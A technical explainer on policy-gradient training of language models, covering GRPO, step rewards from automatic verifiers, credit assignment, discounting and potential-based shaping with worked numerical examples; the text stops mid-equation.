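# How step-by-step rewards from automatic verifiers affect credit assignment and bias in policy-gradient training

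## Policy gradients, outcome rewards and step rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and updating its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to teach language models to solve mathematics problems, write code and operate software tools. In these fields the score often comes from a verifier, a program or model that automatically judges an answer, an action or a final state. For example, a verifier might compare a final answer with the known solution, run a test suite or check each move in a puzzle. Only some verifiers are always correct.

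An outcome reward is a single number for whether the whole task succeeded, and it comes from a verifier that checks only the end of the task. A verifier that can evaluate intermediate work can supply step rewards (also called dense or process rewards), one for each action or turn. With step rewards, a mistake lowers the reward at the step where it happens. But training then optimizes whatever the step verifier measures, including its errors, and that may differ from success.

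### The policy-gradient estimate

A policy assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. For a language model with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where the state is the prompt plus everything that has happened since. We can define an action as one token (the word fragment a model emits at each step of generation), one line of reasoning, or one whole turn such as a tool call. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods that assign credit at each of these levels. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one complete run, from $s_1, a_1, r_1$ to $s_T, a_T, r_T$. Under an outcome reward, every $r_t$ before the last is zero and $r_T$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

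Training aims to raise $J(\theta)$, the expected total reward. Nobody can differentiate a test suite that returns pass or fail, so the gradient of $J$ has to come from somewhere else. Policy-gradient methods get it from the score function, the gradient of the log-probability of an action:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

This vector is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $a$ fastest. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of an expected reward turns into an expectation of reward times score, and sampling can estimate that:

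$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) \right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward of the whole trajectory. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Han and Hu (2026) credit to Williams (1992) and restate for language models in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. To apply it, we run the policy, multiply the summed scores by the reward, and move the parameters in the resulting direction.

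When rewards arrive at several steps, the usual policy gradient weights each action by its return, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The return leaves out rewards from before time $t$ because the action could not have influenced them. With an outcome reward and $\gamma = 1$, every action in the trajectory has the same return, $R$.

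Estimates of this kind are noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the expected update alone as long as the baseline ignores the action, for a simple reason: the score averages to zero. With $p_a$ for the probability of action $a$ in the current state,

$$\sum_a p_a \nabla \log p_a = \nabla \sum_a p_a = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Action probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so raising the probability of some actions lowers the probability of others. The gradient of the log-probability, averaged over actions sampled from the policy, is therefore zero, and multiplying it by a constant leaves the average at zero.

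Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged but can change its variance. Suppose a policy picks the right action with probability 0.3, and its only parameter is the log-odds of that action. The score is then 0.7 for the right action and −0.3 for the wrong one. If the right action gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, the average update is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With a baseline of 0.3, the right action contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the wrong one (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09, so the average is still 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The variance falls from about 0.103 to 0.034. Baselines commonly reduce variance, but this is not guaranteed. If the policy were right with probability 0.7, subtracting its average reward of 0.7 would raise the variance from about 0.019 to 0.034.

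*Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out that a baseline that depends on the action can bias the gradient, because it cannot be factored out of the sum over actions. In the extreme case, the baseline equals the reward of the action taken, so every update is zero even though the true gradient is 0.21.

### GRPO and credit for a whole response

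The reward minus a good baseline estimates the advantage: how much better an action or response did than the policy's average from the same starting point. Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, trains a second network to predict that average, often a network about as large as the policy itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, does without the second network. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

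$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Take four responses to one mathematics problem, of which one reaches the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433.

| Response | What happened | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right answer | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Misread the problem in the first line | 0 | −0.58 |
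| 3 | Sound until an arithmetic slip in the last line | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Guessed | 0 | −0.58 |

The update lowers the probability of the sound lines in response 3 with the same weight as the slip in that response and the guess in response 4. *PAMT* (2026), a paper on machine translation, explains why by rewriting GRPO as a method that places the entire reward on the last token. Every earlier token has only that reward ahead of it, so they all have the same advantage.

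If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, but the group still produces no update. The model therefore learns nothing from four failed responses to a hard prompt, even if one of them was within a line of the answer.

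The group mean includes the response's own reward, so this baseline depends on the action. Han and Hu show that this only scales the update by a constant, which the learning rate can absorb. For a group of $G$ responses, subtracting the group mean gives $(G-1)/G$ times the update from subtracting the mean reward of the other responses (three quarters for a group of four). Their result is for a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation. That division gives more weight to prompts with lopsided results (a group with one success in four divides by 0.433, a group with two in four by 0.5). GRPO's average update is therefore a reweighted version of the gradient of average success, even without step rewards.

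Shao and colleagues also developed a version of GRPO that uses step rewards. A separate model gives a score at the end of each reasoning step, and the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group together. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards, so tokens in different steps of one response can receive different credit.

### The credit assignment problem

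*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes among its training games a 9 × 9 Sudoku with 40 blank cells, in which each turn fills one cell. Suppose a model places 31 digits correctly, gets the 32nd wrong, and never corrects it. The puzzle has only one solution, so the final check returns 0. If another attempt in the group succeeded, this one has a negative advantage, and the update makes all 31 correct fills less likely along with the wrong one. If every attempt in the group failed, the 31 correct fills receive no credit.

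The credit assignment problem is working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result. An outcome reward solves it eventually. Over enough games, correct digits appear in won games more often than wrong digits do, and the expected REINFORCE update is exactly the gradient of the success rate. But a single game gives only one yes-or-no result for 32 or more decisions, so the update has to spread the credit or blame evenly across them.

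Credit assignment gets harder as tasks get longer. Zhang estimates that a response to a grade-school problem takes around 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents that use tools run for 10 to 100 turns or longer, and one reported software-repair setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails, an outcome reward gives a wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct calls after it.

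A step verifier that has the Sudoku solution would accept the first 31 fills and reject the 32nd. It is less obvious how it should label the 33rd, which matches the solution but is placed on a board that can no longer be solved. In early work on step labels, one team marked every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, while another stopped labelling there.

### Where step rewards come from

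Direct checks are the cleanest source of step rewards. For example, a solver can compare a Sudoku fill with the solution, a proof checker can accept or reject an inference, or a rule can test whether a command has the right form. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds such checks from the declared types of a program's components and stresses that they involve no prediction and no step labels. Few tasks allow checks like these. Zhang coded 42 credit-assignment methods and found that 32 were designed for settings where intermediate correctness is unavailable or available only through a proxy.

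When a step can't be checked directly, a trainer can sample several continuations from just before and just after it and use an outcome verifier to check their final answers. The step's credit is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it. If three of four continuations succeed from just before the step and one of four from just after, the credit is −0.5. This estimates the change in the policy's own chance of success, so it has sampling noise and changes as the policy changes.

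The remaining option is to use a model as the judge. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes CAPO, which uses an existing language model to identify wrong reasoning steps and then penalises every token in them. Other judges are process reward models, which developers train on step labels from people, sampled continuations or, more recently, formal verification tools. Model judges cover far more tasks than solvers do, but a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes.

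Rules, sampled continuations and judges can score the same step differently even when each works as intended. For example, a line that only restates an equation is correct, so a rule accepts it, but it barely changes the chance of success, so sampled continuations give it almost no credit. A judge could give it a high or low score, depending on its instructions.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes when a reward is given from how the verifier is trained, since a reward model trained only on final results can still score every step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that supervising steps and supervising final answers led to similar final-answer error on grade-school problems. But models trained directly against final answers used faulty reasoning in at least 12.4% of their solutions with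 correct final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that step labels were clearly better for training a reward model on harder problems. Their best reward model solved 78.2% of a test set by picking among sampled solutions. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result does not show how the reward model's scores would affect training if used as rewards.

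Graded outcome rewards are easy to confuse with step rewards. A coding task might, for example, reward the share of tests that the finished program passes. This reward can take many values, but it arrives only once, at the end, and every token still gets the same credit. It does help when all the responses in a group would get the same pass-or-fail reward. Four programs that all fail the full suite but pass 20%, 50%, 50% and 80% of the tests have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, where a pass-or-fail reward would give no update. The literature uses "dense" both for graded rewards and for rewards given at many steps, and Zhang uses it for a single score covering an entire response.

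### Two meanings of gradient bias

Gradient bias is the difference between the expected update and the gradient of the intended objective. Unlike noise, it does not average out over many samples. Two different objectives are common in work on step rewards, and a step reward described as "unbiased" can be unbiased for only one of them.

Yuan and colleagues measure from the gradient that an exact step verifier would give. Call that gradient $g^\star$, and call the gradient from the verifier actually in use $\hat g$. Bias relative to the exact step verifier is $\hat g - g^\star$, and it comes entirely from the verifier's errors, such as a wrong digit accepted or a right one rejected. Singh and colleagues compare updates with the gradient of expected accuracy on the final answer, $\nabla J$. Bias relative to final success is $\hat g - \nabla J$, and it splits into two parts:

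$$\hat g - \nabla J = (\hat g - g^\star) + (g^\star - \nabla J)$$

Improving the verifier shrinks the first bracket but leaves the second unchanged. For example, a program that checks whether chess moves are legal can be exact, so its bias relative to the exact step verifier is zero. A policy trained only on this program's rewards learns to play legal moves, but its chance of winning may hardly change.

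The second bracket can be misleading because the length of a gradient depends on the scale of the rewards. If step rewards gave a gradient that pointed the same way as $\nabla J$ but was twice as long, the difference would be large, but it would do no more harm than doubling the learning rate. Singh and colleagues therefore measure the angle between the two gradients, which does not depend on their lengths.

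## How step rewards shorten the delay between an action and its credit

A step reward can arrive with the action it judges. An outcome reward arrives only after every later action has had its own effect on the result. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced a way to measure this delay, which they call the response function:

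$$\chi(l; s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t]$$

The first term is the reward we expect $l$ steps later, given the state and the action. The second is the same expectation when we know only the state and the policy still has to draw its action. The difference is the effect of this particular action on the reward at that one later step. Summing the responses over all later steps, with the usual discount, gives the advantage:

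$$A(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l \chi(l; s_t, a_t)$$

The credit horizon of an action is the largest $l$ at which the response is not zero. Rewards more than $l$ steps after the action carry no information about it. If the credit horizon is zero, only the immediate reward carries information about the action.

Suppose a policy gets each step of a four-step task right with probability 0.8, independently of the other steps. The task succeeds only if all four steps are right, so the chance of success at the start is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. A right first step raises that chance to 0.51, and a wrong one lowers it to 0. The table gives the response to the first step under three kinds of reward, with the value for a right step listed first.

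| Reward | $l=0$ | $l=1$ | $l=2$ | $l=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 / −0.41 |
| Check on each step (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | +0.20 / −0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the chance of success | +0.10 / −0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome reward arrives only at the end, while the change in the chance of success and the check on each step both reward the action at the start. The outcome reward and the change in the chance of success have the same total, so they give the action the same advantage at different times. The check on each step has a different total and defines a different objective, although it favours the same first action here.

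Even when a verifier checks each step, an action can affect the rewards for later steps as well as its own. For example, if a wrong digit in a Sudoku leads the policy to enter more wrong digits, the first mistake also affects the rewards for those later entries.

### The delay that the estimator allows

The response function depends on the task, the reward and the policy, but the estimator determines how much of it reaches the update. A discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies the response at lag $l$ by $\gamma^l$, which roughly means dropping everything much further away than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps (20 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$, 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$). As Schulman and colleagues point out, this loses little if the response has died out by then. But if the only reward is at the end, a short estimator horizon removes the credit for early actions. With $\gamma = 0$ and an outcome reward, the first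 three actions in the example would get no credit.

Nearly all frameworks for training language models set $\gamma = 1$, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). When the only reward is terminal, a lower value would mostly make success worth less in a long response than in a short one. Discounting is more common among agent methods that compute a separate return for each step. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes the standard construction for these methods as accumulating discounted rewards backwards from the end of the trajectory. *ProCredit* (2026) shows that, as a side effect, adding one turn to a trajectory lowers the credit of every earlier turn by $1-\gamma$ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. At $\gamma = 0.95$, an extra turn removes 5% of that value, even if the turn was useful.

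Methods with a value function have a second setting. A value function $V(s)$ estimates the expected return from a state, and from it we can compute how much better or worse things went in one step than $V$ predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, adds up these one-step surprises with a further discount $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

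$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the sum reduces to the full return minus $V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$ only the current step remains.

The value $\lambda = 0.95$ is common in robotics and games, but in a long text it can leave early tokens with almost no credit from an outcome reward. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) shows that a reward on the last token $T$ reaches token $t$ with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$, which is about 0.006 at 100 tokens before the end and below $10^{-22}$ at 1,000. The paper therefore recommends $\lambda = 1$ for training the value function, while its method keeps 0.95 for the policy. *VAPO* (2025) adopts the idea of using separate values for the two.

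The policy's estimator can give the final outcome little or no direct weight because the value function has already learned from that outcome at full strength. If token $t$ ruins a solution, a good value function drops at token $t$, and the policy is penalized there. *TPPO* (2026) points out that for language models with $\lambda = 0$, the signal at every token before the last is the change in predicted value. This approach depends on accurate predictions. Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda < 1$ adds bias only when the value function is wrong, while $\gamma < 1$ biases the gradient of total reward however accurate the value function is. For a simulated walking robot, they got the best results with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. Using only the current step ($\lambda = 0$) gave excessive bias and poor performance.

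### Later rewards that an action cannot affect

Every later reward that the estimator includes adds noise, even if the action had no influence on it. The reward at lag $l$ enters the update for action $a_t$ as $r_{t+l}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. If the reward does not depend on the action, given the state, the expectation factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)] = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)] = 0$$

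The second factor is zero because the score always averages to zero, which is also why baselines don't bias the gradient. The term still has variance, which for a single parameter equals $\mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}^2]$ times the mean squared score.

Suppose a task has 40 steps with an independent check on each, the policy passes each check with probability 0.8, and we subtract a baseline of 0.8 from every reward. If the parameter is the log-odds of the right first action, the score is 0.2 for the right action and −0.8 for the wrong one. The immediate check adds an average of 0.16 to the first action's update, with a variance of 0.058. Each of the 39 later checks adds zero on average, with a variance of 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.026. If we credit the action with the whole return, the average update is still 0.16 but the variance rises to about 1.06, so training would need about 18 times as many samples to estimate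 the update equally well. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the extra noise and, in this task, introduces no bias.

Few real tasks have steps this independent. Suppose an agent reads a file before editing it, and the verifier scores only edits. The benefit of reading appears several turns later, so with $\gamma = 0$ the agent gets no credit for it. To shorten the horizon safely, the trainer must first include each action's later benefit in its immediate reward.

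### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping does this with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number attached to each state that should be higher when the state is more promising. The shaped reward adds the discounted change in potential:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over three steps starting from $s_1$, the added terms come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_4)-\Phi(s_3)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_4)-\Phi(s_1)$$

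All the potentials in between cancel, and the same happens over any number of steps. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping changes the return from $s_t$ by exactly $-\Phi(s_t)$. This amount depends on where the policy is but not on what it does next. With $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of actions and the best policies stay the same. The average over actions also falls by $\Phi(s)$, so every advantage is unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) set out this form of shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and traced some well-known failures of shaped rewards to additions that did not have this form. Their proof requires only that $\Phi$ be a function of the state, so even a terrible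 potential preserves the best policies. They also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, we cannot rule out that any other addition will make a worse policy optimal.

The cancellation requires the discount in the shaping term to match the discount in the return and the final potential to be zero. Both conditions are easy to get wrong in practice. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, analyse what happens when training cuts episodes off after $H$ steps and leaves $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ in the return. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that runs out of turns in a state with potential 0.9 keeps the 0.9, nearly as much as it would get for finishing. Setting the last potential to zero subtracts the 0.9 on the final step. Canonaco and colleagues also prove that in goal-reaching tasks the leftover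 term does not change the ranking of policies that reach the goal within the limit, but this helps little early in training, when most attempts fail.

A second proven result limits what shaping can do by itself. In a policy gradient, shaping with $\Phi$ is equivalent to subtracting $\Phi(s)$ as a baseline. This can reduce variance, but if the estimator still sums every reward to the end of the episode, the average update is the same as with the original reward.

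The best potential for shortening the credit horizon is the policy's own value function, $V^\pi$. The shaped reward is then the one-step surprise $\delta_t$ computed with exact values. By definition, $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $r + \gamma V^\pi(s')$ when the policy chooses the action, so the shaped reward has an average of zero in every state the policy might reach. Whatever the policy does at time $t$, the expected shaped reward at $t+1$ and at every step after it is zero. The response is therefore zero for all $l > 0$, and the entire advantage falls on the immediate step:

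$$\tilde\chi(0; s_t, a_t) = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_t) = A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$$

This is the change in the chance of success from the four-step example. Schulman and colleagues use it to reinterpret their estimator as the sum of shaped rewards under the steeper discount $\gamma\lambda$. The shaping moves credit closer to the action, and the steeper discount then discards later terms that are mostly noise.

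Credit from sampled continuations (the success rate after a step minus the success rate before it) estimates this same shaped reward. *TRACE* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools, and notes that an agent can't earn more by padding its trajectory with redundant turns, because the intermediate values cancel and the total depends only on the first and last states. However, *TRACE* computes credit by looking $K$ steps ahead so that late evidence can still count, and the protection against padding is then no longer exact.

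### Cutting the horizon when the potential is wrong

Nobody has the exact value function of a changing policy. A trainer who wants a fixed potential usually starts from a guess at $V^*$, the value function of an optimal policy, based on expert demonstrations, a simpler version of the task or a rule of thumb. If the guess were perfect, always choosing the action with the highest immediate shaped reward would be optimal. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) ask how many steps $k$ of shaped reward a policy should optimise when the guess is off by up to $\epsilon$. They count the immediate reward as the first step, so $k = 1$ corresponds to $\gamma = 0$.

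With $k = 1$ the loss can be severe. Sun and colleagues construct an endless chain of good and bad states in which the guess puts every bad state slightly ahead of the good one. A policy that trusts the guess makes the wrong choice at every step, and its loss is of the order of $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. When the policy instead optimises $k$ steps of shaped reward from every state, their proof gives

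$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\epsilon$$

The $k$ real rewards are exact, so the only error comes from the potential at the end of the window, which discounting reduces to $\gamma^k\epsilon$. This error counts twice because the potential may be too high for the chosen path and too low for the best one. The same error can recur in every later window, and summing the series gives a bound of $2\gamma^k\epsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $19\epsilon$ for windows of 10 steps, $3.1\epsilon$ for 50 and $1.2\epsilon$ for 100.

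Solving for $k$ turns this into a rule for choosing a horizon. To keep the loss below a tolerance $\tau$, it is enough that

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1 + 2\epsilon/\tau)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 0.1, a potential with an error of 0.1 needs 110 steps, and one with an error of 0.01 needs 19. I would not lean hard on these numbers for language models, — 

since the bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the value most language-model training uses. It also assumes a policy that is optimal over $k$ steps in every state, which no neural network guarantees. The qualitative rule is safer: the worse the potential, the longer the horizon has to be.

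Sun and colleagues reported experiments that fit that rule. They learned a value function from an expert's demonstrations, used it as the potential and ran each setting with 25 random seeds. On continuous robot-control tasks, where the learned potential was poor, training needed a $k$ of around 20–30% of the episode length to do well, and the agent learned very little with $k = 1$. Truncation also reduced the variation between runs.

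Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon gradually instead of cutting it at a fixed step. Given a heuristic $h(s)$, again a guess at $V^*$, they change both the reward and the discount:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

The smaller discount removes part of the future from the return, and the heuristic estimates the missing part. The problem is unchanged at $\lambda = 1$, while at $\lambda = 0$ the policy optimises only its immediate reward plus the heuristic's estimate of the next state's value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9.

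Cheng and colleagues split the resulting loss into two parts. Regret is the loss from not fully solving the shortened problem, and a shorter horizon makes it easier to reduce with limited data. Bias is the loss from solving the shortened problem instead of the real one. If the heuristic is within $\epsilon$ of $V^*$, up to a constant offset, then

$$\text{bias} \le \frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon$$

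At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the bias is 119$\epsilon$ for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 4$\epsilon$ for $\lambda = 0.99$. The bound is loose at $\lambda = 1$, where it allows a bias of $\epsilon$ although the true bias is zero. The right horizon therefore depends on how much data the trainer has as well as on the heuristic. Cheng and colleagues start with a low $\lambda$, when data is scarce, and raise it towards 1 as they collect more. Raising $\lambda$ all the way to 1 is not always best within a fixed budget. On a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule kept $\lambda$ close to 0.95 throughout, and performance dropped above 0.98.

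They also give an example in which a heuristic's shape matters more than its source. In a chain of ten states, the values of a random policy rise and fall in the same places as $V^*$, while those of a short-sighted policy do not, even though the short-sighted policy earns more from the starting state. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the heuristic from the random policy led to optimal behaviour, but the one from the short-sighted policy did not.

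The two papers report different results for shaping with the full horizon. Sun and colleagues found that it beat their unshaped baseline on continuous control. Cheng and colleagues found that it did worse than the original reward, and they attribute this to the changed reward scale, to which their base algorithm is sensitive. Both groups found gains from shortening the horizon.

### Why solver-scored training can set the discount to zero

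Yuan and colleagues set $\gamma = 0$ in all three of their games, so they credit each action only with its own reward. They justify this by arguing that the solver that scores the action already provides any lookahead the task needs.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the solver uses breadth-first search to find $D(s)$, the smallest number of moves that completes the puzzle from state $s$. A move earns +1 if it lowers $D$ by one, 0 if it is legal but doesn't lower $D$, and −1 if it is illegal. Pushing a box into a corner may do no visible harm for 20 moves, but the search explores those moves before scoring the push. The negative distance $-D(s)$ acts like a perfect potential for finishing quickly, and only moves that raise it earn +1. The best action therefore has the highest immediate reward, so later rewards aren't needed to identify it. In Sudoku, the unique solution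 likewise shows immediately whether a move is correct.

With $\gamma = 0$, comparing actions also takes little computation. The trainer can sample several actions in one state, score them all and carry out only one, because an action's credit doesn't depend on what follows it.

A push that makes the puzzle unsolvable and a harmless detour both earn 0, so the policy can't learn from the reward which is worse. The reward also accounts for later consequences only as far as the solver's criterion does. In Minesweeper, when no safe move exists, the solver picks the cell with the lowest probability of a mine. That rule ignores how much revealing a cell would help with the next move, and with $\gamma = 0$ the policy can't learn this from later rewards either.

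### How far verifier credit has to reach

Many verifiers measure only the progress made so far. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, tested how large $\gamma$ has to be for such a verifier. In their task, an agent has to identify a hidden target. It can call tools that return noisy evidence at a cost, and it ends the episode by answering. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer, shrunk according to the total cost of the calls. The task is small enough to compute the best policy exactly.

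The verifier scores each call by how much it raised the probability of the currently most likely answer, minus a penalty for making the call. These probabilities are exact, but the scores can still mislead. Suppose the target is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, a tool indicates the right one 65% of the time, and each call multiplies the final reward by 0.98. One result is never enough to make B more likely than A, so a single call leaves the expected accuracy at 0.7 and lowers the expected reward by 0.014. A policy with $\gamma = 0$ therefore answers immediately. But two results in favour of B do change the answer. The best plan is to call once, call again only if the first result favours B, and then answer, which gives an expected reward of 0.72. The possible second call adds an expected 0.035, discounted by $\gamma$, to the first call's return, so the first call has a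 positive expected return once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.4.

At $\gamma = 1$, the verifier's scores add up to the expected outcome minus a constant, through the same cancellation as in shaping, so the best actions are also the best for the outcome. This isn't guaranteed for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, because Wu and colleagues kept the reward fixed as they varied the discount, so the shaping term didn't match the discount. Their condition for safety is that, at every history, each action that is best for the discounted verifier score must also be best for the outcome.

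They checked this condition on 4,096 histories, and on a set of 1,024 histories chosen because the outcome-optimal plan and the one-step plan clearly disagree on them. They also trained a small transformer five times at each of ten discounts. The table gives selected results. "Agreement" is how often the trained policy's top action matched the outcome-optimal plan on the 1,024 histories.

| $\gamma$ | Violations in 4,096 | Violations in 1,024 | Agreement | Average outcome reward |
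|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,540 | 1,024 | 6.9% | 0.711 |
| 0.50 | 1,076 | 836 | 21.0% | 0.725 |
| 0.70 | 628 | 482 | 49.0% | 0.737 |
| 0.90 | 110 | 58 | 84.3% | 0.748 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 0 | 87.8% | 0.750 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 88.6% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 87.9% | 0.750 |

The trained policies follow the objective closely. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 produces most of the gain in reward, and the 24 violations left at 0.95 do not measurably change the average. The exact threshold on the larger set is less certain than the counts of zero violations imply. At 0.99, the smallest margin between a best and a worse action was only 0.000014, and Wu and colleagues warn that numerical error could affect its sign.

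The rule of thumb that $\gamma$ covers $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps would have been too optimistic in this study. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it gives 10 steps, and a limit of six calls was already longer than anything in training. Yet the wrong action still ranked highest in 110 histories. Discounting slightly shrinks every later gain, even those well inside the horizon, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal value.

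Wu and colleagues could not fix the problem at $\gamma = 0$ by adjusting the verifier. They tried 12 versions that weighed confidence and evidence differently, and all of them violated the condition on at least 37.6% of the 4,096 histories. They then fixed it with proper shaping, adding a potential to the outcome reward and keeping $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero. Although they deliberately distorted the potential by up to 5% of the outcome scale, the trained policy was almost as close to the optimal one as a policy trained on the outcome reward alone. Their distances from the optimal policy were 0.046 and 0.043, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different), compared with 0.219 for the policy trained on one-step verifier scores.

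Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a text version of the task also produced the contrast between outcome rewards and one-step scores. The model trained on outcome rewards stayed closer to the optimal plan, and the one trained on one-step scores stayed closer to the short-sighted plan, including on wordings that neither had seen in training.

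## How the learning signal changes with the number of steps

An outcome reward on a long task arrives late, and it is also rarely positive. Yuan and colleagues isolated the second effect with a small example in the first version of their paper (May 2026). Like the earlier four-step task, the example has $T$ independent steps, each right with probability $p$, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. A single parameter $\theta$, the log-odds that a step is right, sets $p$ for all the steps.

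### A chain of independent steps

Let $a_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score of the step is then $a_t - p$. With step rewards, a discount of zero and a baseline of $p$, the step also has an advantage of $a_t - p$, so it contributes $(a_t-p)^2$ to the update. The average of that square is the variance of a yes-or-no variable, $p(1-p)$, and over the whole chain

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{step}}] = T\,p(1-p)$$

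With an outcome reward, only successful trajectories count towards the average. In a success every score equals $1-p$, so the scores sum to $T(1-p)$, and successes have probability $p^T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{outcome}}] = T\,p^T(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.9$ and 10 steps, the average update is 0.90 with step rewards and 0.35 with an outcome reward. At 50 steps, the averages are 4.5 and 0.026. The step-reward update grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the outcome-reward update shrinks exponentially once the chain is long.

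The size of an update matters less than it might seem from these numbers. Adam, the optimiser Yuan and colleagues used, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its typical size, so a constant factor mostly cancels. This division does not remove noise, so a fairer comparison is the square of the average update divided by the update's variance, for one trajectory. Averaging over $n$ independent trajectories multiplies this ratio by $n$.

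For step rewards, $(a_t-p)^2$ equals $(1-p)^2$ with probability $p$ and $p^2$ otherwise. The two values differ by $2p-1$, so the variance per step is $p(1-p)(2p-1)^2$, and the steps are independent:

$$\frac{(\text{mean})^2}{\text{variance}} = \frac{T\,p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^2}$$

At $p = 0.9$ this is $0.14\,T$. For the outcome reward, write $q = p^T$ for the chance of success and use $q$ as the baseline. Separating successes from failures gives

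$$\text{variance} = q(1-2q)\,T^2(1-p)^2 + q^2\,T p(1-p) - q^2\,T^2(1-p)^2$$

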